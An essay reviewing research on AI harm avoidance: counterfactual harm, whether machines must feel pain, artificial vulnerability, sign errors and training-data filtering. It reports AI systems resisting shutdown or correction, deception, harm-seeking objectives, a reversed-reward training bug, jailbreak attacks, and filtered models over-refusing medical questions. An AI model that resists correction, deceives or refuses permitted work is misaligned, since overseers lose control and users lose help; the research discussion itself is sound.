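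Richens, Beard and Thompson conclude that standard machine learning cannot avoid harm robustly, because its objectives are factual. Their theorems don't fully support this conclusion in practice. The theorems show that a harmful shift exists for each objective, but they don't show that a hospital is likely to encounter it.

Theorem 3 depends on ties, because an agent that maximises the true utility can take a strictly harmful action only if another action has exactly the same expected utility. If treatment 2 saved 81% of patients, it would no longer count as strictly harmful, although it would still kill the other 19%.

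The theorem is also awkward support for the functional view, because it applies even to an agent that models suffering perfectly and gives it exactly as much weight as the patient would. Such an agent already does everything the functional view requires. It fails only because it doesn't distinguish deaths it causes from deaths it fails to prevent. Theorems 3 and 4 therefore support a further requirement, a comparison with a default, rather than the need to represent suffering as such.

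The penalty can still make a practical difference. Richens, Beard and Thompson applied it to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model of how symptoms respond to dose that other researchers had fitted to randomised trial data. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with no harm aversion and 17.3 mg with *λ* set to 100. Near the best dose, a higher dose improved symptoms slightly on average but caused much more harm, so a lower dose could remove 90% of the expected harm while losing only 2% of the benefit. Harm here means symptoms that turn out worse than they would have been without the drug. The calculation leaves out side effects, so it is a poor guide to the total harm the drug does.

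In the same model, harm can also arise without a tie. An agent can choose cautious doses by penalising variability in the outcome, which is a factual objective. This works in the original model, where variability rises with the dose. Richens, Beard and Thompson then imagine a shift after which untreated patients vary a great deal and higher doses make them more alike. Penalising variability now leads to a dose with lower expected benefit and higher expected harm than maximising the benefit would. The example is artificial, but it shows that a proxy for caution can increase harm when conditions change.

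### Objections to the comparison

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), object that the comparative account covers only "but-for" causes, without which the outcome would not have happened. Suppose two infusion pumps each give a patient a lethal overdose at the same moment. Switching off either pump alone would not have saved the patient, so the simple comparison implies that neither overdose harmed the patient. Richens, Beard and Thompson reply that a more elaborate version of their measure, which follows the path from action to outcome, handles such cases.

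Richens, Beard and Thompson measure harm against a default action, while Beckers, Chockler and Halpern measure it against a default level of utility that depends on the context. The difference matters when a system leaves a patient in agony. If the default action is to give no drug, then giving no drug can never cause harm, because the formula compares that action with itself. If the default is the level of utility that patients can normally expect in a hospital, leaving the patient in agony can count as harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson can get a similar result by taking standard clinical practice as the default action. Either way, someone has to choose the default, and a bad choice could make neglect look harmless.

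Richens, Beard and Thompson argue in turn that the rival definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions and is too hard to compute for large models. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern expect models used to decide questions of harm to have few variables, each with few values, so that checking every possibility is feasible. That may be true of a court case, but doses and outcomes in the aripiprazole model vary continuously.

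Some statisticians reject the whole approach. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call a closely related proposal by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and his collaborators "dangerously misguided". Their practical objection is that nobody can observe both what happened to a treated patient and what would have happened to that patient without treatment. In one of their examples, 49% of treated patients recover and 21% of untreated ones. These figures fit both a treatment that harms nobody and one that harms 21% of patients. Similarly, a randomised trial that recorded only survival would give identical results for the two treatments in the table above.

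Dawid and Senn also object on ethical grounds. Treating each patient with whatever gives them the best chance of recovery produces the most recoveries overall, so any rule that leads to different decisions produces fewer. Sarvet and Stensrud likewise argue in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) that, in general, more people will die under a policy that weighs counterfactual harm than under one that considers only outcomes.

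In *Russian roulette* (2024), Gelman and Mikhaeil illustrate this with a forced choice between two revolvers, one with six chambers and one with seven, each containing one bullet. The seven-chamber gun is safer. But the guns spin independently, so choosing it has a 6/42 chance of saving someone whom the other would have killed, and a 5/42 chance of killing someone whom the other would have spared. If a life saved counts for half as much as a life taken, the expected value of choosing the safer gun is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, and the rule selects the more dangerous one. With the penalty that Richens, Beard and Thompson use, and the six-chamber gun as the default, any harm aversion above 0.2 gives the same result. They used values of up to 100 for aripiprazole.

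In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) answer the charge that such preferences are incoherent. They prove that the preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility when defined over everything that could have happened under each action. The preferences appear to violate the axioms when one considers only what did happen. The paper also applies the numbers from the roulette example to bail decisions. Suppose 86% of defendants would avoid rearrest if a judge required cash bail, compared with 83% if the judge released them without it. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of 14% of defendants and causes the rearrest of 12%. A judge who thinks the state should be especially reluctant to cause harm could reasonably prefer release.

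This reply shows that a harm-averse agent can be consistent, but consistency doesn't make the agent's choice of revolver any better. The reply also doesn't solve the problem of measurement. Koch and colleagues report that data can determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility only if the utility is "additive", meaning that its expected value depends only on how often each outcome occurs under each action. The harm penalty is not additive, because it depends on the combination of outcomes the same patient would have under the two actions.

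With extra assumptions, researchers can estimate harm from data, or at least set limits on it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, studied systems that give a human expert a shortlist of answers to choose from. Such a system does harm if the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the shortlist. If shortening a list that still contains the right answer never makes an expert do worse, harm occurs exactly when the shortlist omits the right answer and the expert would have chosen it alone. Researchers cannot test this assumption, but they can test a weaker version that gives upper and lower limits on the harm. Using data from two studies of human experts, the team found a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

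The two approaches disagree less about decisions than their language suggests. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that both lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. They need not conflict over treatments 1 and 2 either. Survival is equal under both treatments, so a doctor who knew from the biology which one was sometimes lethal could avoid it without lowering survival. The approaches conflict when a system accepts lower survival to cause fewer of the deaths itself. A modest aversion to harm that only breaks ties and near-ties seems defensible, but a large one is hard to justify to the additional patients who would die.

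The functional view does not depend on which side of this dispute is right. Dawid and Senn's rule still requires predicting how each treatment would affect the patient and ranks treatments by that prediction. If the outcome includes suffering as well as death, a system that follows their rule predicts harm and counts it against its actions. Their objections therefore weaken the argument from Theorems 3 and 4 but do not affect the results about causal models or omitted attributes.

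## The case that a system must itself be able to suffer

Some philosophers and neuroscientists think a system that can't suffer either won't understand harm or won't care about it. They argue that most people avoid hurting each other because they know what pain feels like. The functional view leaves this out, since it holds that a dosing system needs only an accurate prediction of the patient's pain and a large enough penalty for causing it. The philosophical version of the argument is mainly about who can be morally responsible, while the engineering version is about how machines will behave.

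### Véliz's argument

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no conscious experience. The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines one that acts as people do in moral matters. It gives to charity and sometimes betrays a friend, but it feels no empathy or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of the jobs they do, such as choosing whom to hire, and that neither can be a moral agent. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

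1. A moral agent must be autonomous and accountable.
2. Both require moral understanding, including an understanding of what it is to hurt someone.
3. Nobody can understand what it is to inflict pain without having felt pain.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. Algorithms are therefore not moral agents.

Véliz defines autonomy as governing oneself by responding to reasons. Acting without help is not enough, since a tornado does that. On her account, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is not responding to the person's aching arms as a reason. It has no desire to relieve them and no idea what aching arms feel like, so it is only following an instruction. Accountability means being answerable to others and open to blame. When an algorithm steers poor people towards expensive, low-quality colleges, the victims seek redress from the people who built and ran it, and nobody would think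 of punishing the algorithm.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that understanding pain requires having felt it. Véliz holds that a moral agent must know what some pain is like, though not necessarily the same pain, since someone who has never given birth can still empathise with a woman in labour. People who consider hurting someone may remember being hurt and flinch, which helps to hold them back. Here she follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act morally. For a machine that feels nothing, she writes, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps ranked by a number. The harm penalty that Richens, Beard and Thompson proposed is such a number.

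### Whether moral agency prevents harm

Even if this argument is sound, it doesn't show that unfeeling systems will hurt more people. An infusion pump with a fixed dose limit is not a moral agent but may never injure anyone, while a torturer can understand pain very well. In Véliz's thought experiment, a moral zombie by definition behaves exactly as a person would, so it causes exactly as much suffering as that person, whether or not it is a moral agent. Her main practical worry is about accountability rather than the amount of harm. If the public holds algorithms responsible for the harm they cause, their designers may escape blame.

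Véliz argues separately that unfeeling machines would be unreliable. She doubts that engineers will ever build a complete moral zombie, because she thinks that no set of rules can capture morality and that a machine following instructions can only pursue proxies for moral reasons. For example, a robot told not to make people cry will refuse to vaccinate children. A programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but the robot may still go wrong in any case nobody has listed.

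This is a good argument against using tears as a proxy for suffering. But a system that has never felt a needle could still handle the vaccination correctly by predicting that a moment's pain will help prevent a serious illness. The example supports a requirement for feeling only if a system that has never felt pain can't represent it except through another proxy.

In *The human biological advantage over AI*, William Stewart (2024) argues that any ethical system an AI developed would be "unreliable over time", because the AI would lack a central nervous system and so could not feel the effects of its actions. The AI might act lovingly, but only until a calculation favoured something else. Stewart also thinks that a nervous system has to grow biologically and that nobody can manufacture or simulate one, so in his view no artificial system could meet this requirement.

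His worry applies to a system that is kind only as a means to some other goal. If avoiding suffering is part of the goal itself, a calculation that ignored the patient's suffering would be a mistake by the system's own standard. Feeling doesn't guarantee consistent kindness either, since people sometimes hurt those they love in anger.

### Semler on understanding without feeling

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), Jen Semler argues that a robot with no conscious experience could be a moral agent. It would have to act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them, and she argues that none of these abilities requires consciousness. If she is right, they don't require being able to feel pain either.

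Semler's account of the concept of pain matters most for avoiding harm. A robot that had never felt pain could not know what pain feels like, but it could still know what causes pain, how pain affects behaviour, that people in pain want it to stop, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to work out its obligations. She treats understanding similarly, using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong, put that explanation in their own words, and reach the right conclusion about a similar case. None of these abilities seems to involve feeling.

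Semler also questions how much people's own experience helps them understand others' suffering. Someone who has felt ordinary sadness does not thereby understand depression. People know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they can't imagine what its suffering is like. But someone who had never felt anything bad might not see why the octopus's state mattered, which weakens the example. Véliz could say that people learn from their own pain that pain is bad, and then extend this to the octopus. Semler replies that her opponents need to explain why knowing that pain is bad, without having felt it, would not be enough for moral understanding.

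Semler separates desires from feelings in her account of motivation. A teacher can want a marker to write on the board without feeling anything in wanting it. Similarly, a robot could want others to be well off, and that desire could motivate it to act. Semler acknowledges that her argument is partly speculative, because nothing today has moral understanding without consciousness.

Many philosophers hold that a company can be a moral agent, and a company as such feels nothing, so companies might seem to be a counterexample to the consciousness requirement. But as Semler notes, a company has conscious members, so a defender of the requirement can say that they supply the consciousness, much as the volunteers in Mainz felt pain in place of the factory robots.

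In practice, a dosing system's inability to feel pain matters if it leads to worse decisions. It might do so when the system has to compare pains, such as a day of dull aching with a minute of agony. A doctor who has felt both can draw on memory. The system could instead learn from the choices thousands of patients made when they faced such trade-offs, which might be a better guide to a stranger's preferences than one doctor's memory. Neither method gives direct access to the pain of a patient who can't communicate.

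### Building a vulnerable machine

The engineering version of the argument compares AI systems with people who can read others' feelings but are not moved by them. In *Preventing Antisocial Robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on cognitive empathy, or working out what others feel, and on performing sympathy. They say it has neglected affective empathy, or being moved by what others feel in a way that resembles feeling it oneself. They think this imbalance promotes sociopathic behaviour, and that preventing it requires machines that are "artificially vulnerable" as well as fully empathic. The comparison depends on how people with reduced empathy behave, which a later section examines.

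The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, one of the team, had already described such a machine with Kingson Man in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Their proposal builds on homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps conditions such as its temperature within the range it needs to survive. In a passage that *Mind the matter* quotes, they propose to begin by "introducing vulnerability", whereas engineers usually make robots tougher to help them cope with damage. The robot would have a soft body that it must keep within a narrow range of conditions. It would then have a reason to prefer some situations to others, because its survival would depend on them, and its internal signals about how well it was doing would play a role similar to that of feelings.

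Reinforcement learning offers a way to turn this into a program. The designer chooses a set point for each internal variable, such as a battery's charge, and defines a "drive" *D* that grows as the variable moves away from it. The machine's reward for each step is

*r = β × (D before − D after)*

where *β* is a positive constant. The machine therefore gains by correcting a shortage and loses by letting one develop.

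This makes the machine look after itself, but it doesn't yet make it care about anyone else. Crable writes in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, a University of Southern California news article, that undesired actions would upset the balance of the machine's internal variables and good actions would stabilise it. Someone would still have to decide which actions are undesired. If designers did this with a list, the machine's "health" would be another behavioural proxy. Damasio takes a broader view in the article and thinks an empathic AI must plan and act as though whatever hurts or helps other beings were happening to the AI itself. Read literally, this is a requirement on planning and behaviour, which a system could meet without feeling anything.

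It is also unclear whether a homeostatic machine would feel anything. Angelica Lim and Nilay Yalçin point out that a robot vacuum cleaner already returns to its charger when its battery runs low, yet hardly anyone thinks it feels hungry. In *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026), they ask what would distinguish a robot with a low battery from one that felt bad about it. One answer they consider is a central unit that labels bodily states as good or bad. It would be modelled on the insula, a human brain region involved in feeling pain and in empathy. They doubt that a preprogrammed table of bad states and responses would be enough, and suggest that a robot might need to develop through experience with caregivers, as a child does. Lim and a colleague had earlier built a basic robot of this kind. Such a history might make a robot's empathy seem more authentic, but it wouldn't show that the robot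 felt anything.

### An experiment with hungry agents

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tested whether vulnerable agents would help each other. In the simplest simulation, one agent has food and its partner can't reach any. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of falling to low at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. At every step, the agent with the food either eats or passes food to its partner. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

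The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. In some versions, the team coupled the agents by adding half of the partner's drive to that of the agent with the food:

*D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner)*

Suppose the agent has high energy and its partner has low energy. If the agent passes the food, it takes a 10% risk of low energy itself, which adds about 0.29 to its expected drive. Without the coupling, the agent gains nothing by passing the food, so it does better to eat. The coupling makes passing the food worthwhile because feeding the partner then lowers the agent's drive by about 1.47.

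Some of the trained agents could only observe the partner's energy, which Yoshida and Man call cognitive empathy. Others had only the coupling, called affective empathy, and the rest had both or neither. Only agents with the coupling kept both themselves and their partners alive for long. Agents that could see that the partner was hungry but lacked the coupling rarely helped. Agents with only the coupling passed food indiscriminately, while those with both passed it more often when the partner needed it.

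In this experiment, "affective empathy" is one term in a reward function, and nothing in the program suggests that the agents feel anything, so the result doesn't show that machines must feel empathy to behave well. The functional view predicts the same result, because an agent has no reason to protect what its objective omits. Vulnerability alone wasn't enough to make agents help, since every agent with food was vulnerable, including the ones that let their partners starve. The experiment also didn't test whether vulnerability was necessary, because it had no agent that counted its partner's need but had no needs of its own. And since no agent could injure another, the experiment tested helping more than avoiding harm.

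Another of their experiments gives an agent's own states a more useful role. The agent could no longer read its partner's energy directly and saw only an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed formula produced from that energy. Both agents used the same formula. The agent learned to decode its own expressions, because it knew its own energy, and then applied the decoder to its partner. In this version, the agent had to carry food along a corridor. The table shows the average number of steps a run lasted, for agents whose observations included the decoded state where they had cognitive empathy:

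| | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy only | 342 | 295 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

An agent that starts at its set point and never eats would die after about 333 steps, so the uncoupled agents did little or nothing for their partners. Training the decoder helped the coupled agents, but results with an untrained decoder varied widely between runs.

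This is perhaps the best case for giving a machine states of its own, because the machine can then learn what another's expressions mean without anyone labelling them. But the method works only if both parties express their states in the same way. A robot that shows a low battery with a warning light could not learn from it what a person's grimace means. Even among animals, someone who learned to read expressions from human faces might misread a pig's. The method also requires only that the machine's states be measurable, whether or not the machine feels them.

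### Whether self-interest leads to care

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that concern for others can grow out of a mortal agent's concern for itself. An agent that can die has to preserve its "empowerment", roughly the range of futures it can bring about, which falls to zero at death. Other agents can widen that range by sharing resources and information. The agent may therefore do better over a long enough period by protecting them, and it may come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself.

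Some of the people who most need care have little to offer in return. An unconscious patient does nothing to increase a medical robot's options, so the robot would have no reason of this kind to keep the patient alive. Empowerment is also a poor measure of suffering. Sedating a patient in agony reduces what the patient can do, so an agent that cared only about people's options might withhold the sedative.

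Christov-Moore and colleagues cite evidence that agents without coupling failed to care for their partners even when they could observe their partners' needs. This fits their emphasis on extending the self to include others, but it also suggests that a designer may have to build in the extension. In one of Yoshida and Man's simulations, both agents could move around a field, and either might have an accident, after which only its partner could revive it. Each had a selfish reason to keep the other alive, yet agents without coupling didn't learn to help. But this isn't a fair test of long-term self-interest, because each agent had an accident at most about once in 2,000 steps, and the training discounted a reward 500 steps away to less than 1% of its value.

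### Self-other overlap

Self-other overlap is a training method that borrows from research on empathy without requiring a machine to feel. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) further train a model on contrasting inputs, some about the model itself and others about someone else, with the aim of making it represent itself and others more similarly. This might discourage deception, because a deceiver has to keep what it knows separate from what it wants someone else to believe. They applied the method to language models and simple reinforcement-learning environments, and report that it significantly reduced deception by the reinforcement-learning agents.

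A system that deceives less can still cause harm, since a dosing system could be honest about an overdose. The method also gives a model no reason to care about others unless it already cares about itself. If a system were indifferent to its own shutdown, learning to treat a patient's death the same way would make it indifferent to that too. Damasio's artificial vulnerability could supply the missing self-concern. But the training must preserve some differences between self and other, because a patient, unlike the machine, may be allergic to a drug.

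### The cost of machines that suffer

Lim and Yalçin object on moral grounds that building a robot that can really feel pain would be close to inflicting pain on it, and they ask whether the benefit could justify this. *Artificial consciousness* cites a proposal for a moratorium until 2050 on research into artificial consciousness, on the grounds that a conscious machine might be able to suffer. It also describes attempts, partly inspired by Buddhist meditation, to work out how a machine could be conscious without suffering. Such a machine might avoid the moral objection, but it would not be safe if only a being that can suffer will reliably avoid causing suffering.

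This is a problem for supporters of artificial vulnerability. If a machine feels nothing and behaves well because its reward function includes other people's needs, then feeling was unnecessary. If it behaves well only because it suffers, a hospital that wants safe machines has to create beings that it can hurt. That could still be justified if no other method worked, but the experiments so far give no reason to think that is the case.

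Lim and Yalçin also object that a robot that wants to reduce its own pain would have something like a survival instinct, and might act against whatever causes the pain, including the people who want its empathy. Christov-Moore and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. But they argue that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may be more willing to accept correction because they share people's priorities.

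Human behaviour gives this reply only limited support, because people share the same vulnerability and still kill in self-defence, or for food when it is scarce. How a vulnerable agent treats others depends on how much weight it gives their needs. Yoshida and Man's agents counted a partner's need half as much as their own, so when both were equally hungry, an agent reduced its drive by 2.9 if it ate and by only 1.5 if it shared. A medical robot with the same weighting would recharge itself before helping a patient in equal need. Designers could give the patient's need far more weight than the robot's, or remove the robot's own needs from its drive altogether. Either change would weaken the motive for self-defence, but removing the robot's needs would also remove the vulnerability meant to make it care.

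## The case that representing suffering adds danger

A dosing system that can predict which dose will leave a patient in the least pain can also predict which dose will leave the patient in the most, and its objective determines which one it gives. Some people therefore think that representing suffering accurately is not enough to make a system safe and could make it more dangerous. Their worry applies to any system that can rank outcomes by how much suffering they contain, whether or not the system feels anything.

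### Sign errors

*Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the best-known version of this argument. Yudkowsky calls a risk "hyperexistential" if the outcome would be worse than an AI quickly killing everyone. Suppose an AI has an exact formula *V* for everything people value and chooses whatever scores highest. In a badly designed system, a cosmic ray striking a memory chip could flip one sign and make the AI maximise −*V* instead. The AI would then look for the worst outcome that *V* can describe. If *V* describes suffering accurately, that might mean keeping as many people as possible alive in agony.

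An AI that only maximised paperclips might kill everyone for the materials, but it would have no reason to spend resources on keeping people in pain. If the sign of its goal were reversed, it would just get rid of paperclips.

Extortion is a related danger. Someone who wanted to control the first AI could threaten to bring about whatever *V* ranks lowest, so a detailed *V* also identifies the most effective threat.

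Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy to the objective, so that the AI treats something harmless, such as a piece of paper with a certain string of characters on it, as the worst thing that could happen. After a sign error, the AI would fill the universe with these papers instead of torturing anyone. He thinks this would fail because the AI would see that the papers were a threat only because its objective singled them out, and would drop the decoy when it designed a successor. A better decoy might be an unimportant event that would sometimes happen anyway, with a weight low enough that the AI would spend little effort preventing it.

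He prefers to leave the dangerous information out. An early advanced AI would do limited tasks and avoid any side effects its operators had not approved, so it would not need a description of the worst ones. People labelling examples for it would give death and anything worse than death the same "bad" label. If the sign of its objective were reversed, such an AI might still kill everyone, but the objective would not single out torture.

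This is an argument against representing the worst suffering in detail, and it is compatible with an AI counting death as bad. Yudkowsky also doesn't think designers must always stay far from a bad design. A calculator that answers 34 to 17 + 17 is close to one that answers −34, and engineers simply try to prevent the error. He treats fates worse than death differently because even a tiny chance of them matters, and because so few objectives lead to them that designers can stay far from those objectives.

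His solution would work poorly for a dosing system. He suggests a second label for bad outcomes short of death, which the AI would report to its operators. But a dosing system constantly has to weigh more pain against a slightly higher risk of death. If it had only the two labels, it would have to call a doctor for most of its decisions.

Proxies can have sign errors too. With its rules reversed, the burn-surgery program would withhold the opioid from patients under stress and give more to those who already had plenty. This could injure someone, but a program with one index and one drug can't search for anything worse. The danger from a sign error therefore depends on how accurately the objective tracks suffering and on how much the system can do.

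### The reversed reward of 2019

A sign error did reverse a language model's objective during experiments that Ziegler and colleagues describe in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They wanted the model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Human labellers read each passage with four possible continuations and picked the best. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to give any continuation a score *r*. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to write high-scoring continuations, with a penalty for straying too far from its original way of writing, which kept the text readable. For a penalty of strength *β*, the ideal result is

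*probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(r/β)*

If *β* is 0.5 and two continuations start out equally likely, a two-point lead makes the higher-scoring one about 55 times as likely as the other.

While reorganising their code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model still had to write natural English rather than the incoherent text that a reversed reward would usually produce. In effect the exponent became −*r*/*β*, and the continuation that labellers would have liked less was now 55 times as likely. The instructions had told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. So the model quickly learned to write nothing but sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage. The researchers were asleep and noticed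 only when training had finished. They suggest that labellers should be able to stop a training run, much as workers in a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the production line.

The incident shows that a sign error can produce a system that competently pursues the opposite of what its designers wanted. It doesn't prove that representing suffering is dangerous. The reward model predicted which text labellers would choose, so it was a behavioural proxy, and nothing in the experiment measured suffering. The failure also depended on the bug happening to preserve the pressure to write readable text. A sign error that produced gibberish would have done much less damage.

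The model also produced the text its reward model scored lowest, which may not have been the most harmful text possible. A flawed measure of suffering would make a system worse at maximising suffering as well as at minimising it. The flaws therefore give some accidental protection, which designers would lose as they improved the measure.

### A negative weight on harm

The harm-averse agent that Richens, Beard and Thompson proposed has the same weakness. It maximises utility minus weighted harm, *V* = *U* − *λh*. They note that a negative *λ* makes the agent "harm seeking", meaning that it will accept lower expected utility to increase expected harm.

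In the earlier choice between two treatments with equal survival, such an agent would prefer treatment 2, which kills some patients. With *λ* at −1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. The agent would still choose treatment 2 if it saved only 75% of patients and caused the same number of deaths.

The size of the weight matters as well as its sign. An action's expected utility, measured against the default, is its benefit minus its harm, so the agent in effect maximises

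*benefit − (1 + λ) × harm*

When harm aversion is between 0 and −1, the agent still counts harm against an action, but less than it counts benefit in its favour. At −1 it ignores harm, and below −1 it gains by killing patients who would have survived. A stronger penalty for harm makes the agent more cautious, but also more dangerous if the sign is wrong. If someone reversed the sign of the largest harm aversion in the aripiprazole example, 100, the agent would value causing a death 99 times as much as saving a life.

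Directions inside language models can be reversed too. *A Coin Flip Per Token*, a 2026 paper on steering, identifies features that researchers can use to make a model less toxic, and acknowledges that steering them the opposite way could make it more toxic. A later section covers experiments in which steering along a pain direction led to destructive choices.

### Adding toxic text to training data

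If representing harm makes a model more dangerous, a model that has seen less harmful material should be safer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small language model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each version twice.

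They expected toxic text to give the model a more distinct representation of toxicity. A network with more concepts than dimensions has to let their directions overlap, so changing one concept can disturb another. They measured the entanglement of a concept *i* as

*E(i) = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j*

where each *v* is a direction of length one. A value of 0 means that the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. In a toy network with four dimensions and 12 concepts, rare concepts were more entangled than common ones, and their entanglement fell as the team added examples of them.

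The evidence from Olmo-1B is less direct. Probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with 25% forum text than in the clean one. The gain was larger among the attention heads with the most accurate probes, which were later targeted for steering.

The team then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. This table gives toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for text that the models wrote in response to prompts about 13 demographic groups:

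| Method | Clean text only | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Polite instructions in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on some toxic text was more toxic at first but easier to correct. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training text was toxic, and higher shares gave smaller improvements. Strong steering also damaged general language ability, and did more damage to the toxic-trained model. But weak steering of that model produced less toxicity on these prompts than strong steering of the clean one, and did much less damage. On a second set of prompts, strong steering of the clean model produced less toxicity.

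Li and colleagues also used an automated attack to search for prompts that would make the models produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests to the clean model and 38.5% of requests to the other model. The difference is only 15 requests, so it is weak evidence.

These results count against ignorance as a general safety strategy, but they partly support the worry about representation, because the model with the better representation behaved worse until someone corrected it. Toxicity is a property of language, and a model could recognise abuse while representing little about the pain it causes.

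### Learning that harm is bad

Toxic forum posts show a model what abuse looks like but seldom explain what is wrong with it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, gave them safety training, and then trained them further on harmless maths problems, which often weakens safety training. A model initially trained on ordinary web data then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for a model initially trained on only the safest web text.

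Adding harmful material that another model had rewritten with context and warnings lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals then lowered it to 25.1%, and texts explaining why certain acts are wrong lowered it to 20.0%. The effects are hard to separate because of the order in which the material was added, but the results suggest that how a text presents harm matters as much as whether it mentions harm.

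The team reduced the rate to about 8% by also inserting a special marker into unsafe training text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. This label for harm illustrates the sign problem, since a programmer who discarded the other half would have built a search for harmful text.

Filtering does sometimes help. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI systems misbehaving. They then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in scenarios about, for example, deception or avoiding shutdown. The unfiltered model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering lowered this rate to 31%, while adding more stories of misbehaviour raised it to 51%. But the rate fell to 9% when they added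 stories of AI systems behaving well, many of which described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it.

After further training to make the models helpful and safe, the model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier to correct, as in the toxicity experiments. However, choosing between two written options is an easy test, and the results are weak evidence of what a model would do over a long task.

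### Withholding technical knowledge

Someone can know that poisoning people is wrong without knowing which chemicals to mix. Developers could similarly teach a model that a harm is bad while withholding instructions for causing it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered biology text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, through up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text). O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but poorly for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which need no specialist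 knowledge. This hypothesis reconciles the experiments, but nobody has yet tested it by varying both kinds of material in the same models.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) strengthened the case for withholding facts. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and removed individual medical words and phrases from the training text. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. After the same refusal training, it also refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary questions.

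Rathi and Radford suggest that the model was only separating familiar text from unfamiliar text, so this result may not show that a model can do without a concept of what it refuses. Probes on the filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Such a model can refuse a whole subject, but it can't reliably pick out the dangerous questions within it.

*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that works against learning medical text, and reports a better trade-off than that training alone. Its largest model has only about a billion parameters, and it too substitutes medicine for weapons knowledge, so neither study shows how well the approach would work for real weapons knowledge in a frontier model.

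Ignorance is also hard to guarantee. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still answer questions about the biology filtered out of their training data when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a model with a search engine might recover what its developers removed. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators still produced unsafe pictures 13–23% of the time after filtering had removed every training image that any of its automated judges flagged. Developers still filter training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and personal data and then adding separate safety training.

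Filtering can harm people who need the information it removes. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of such filters, cites a text whose removal would deprive people with a medical condition of health advice. In response to a question, one of Rathi and Radford's filtered models generated the false statement that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

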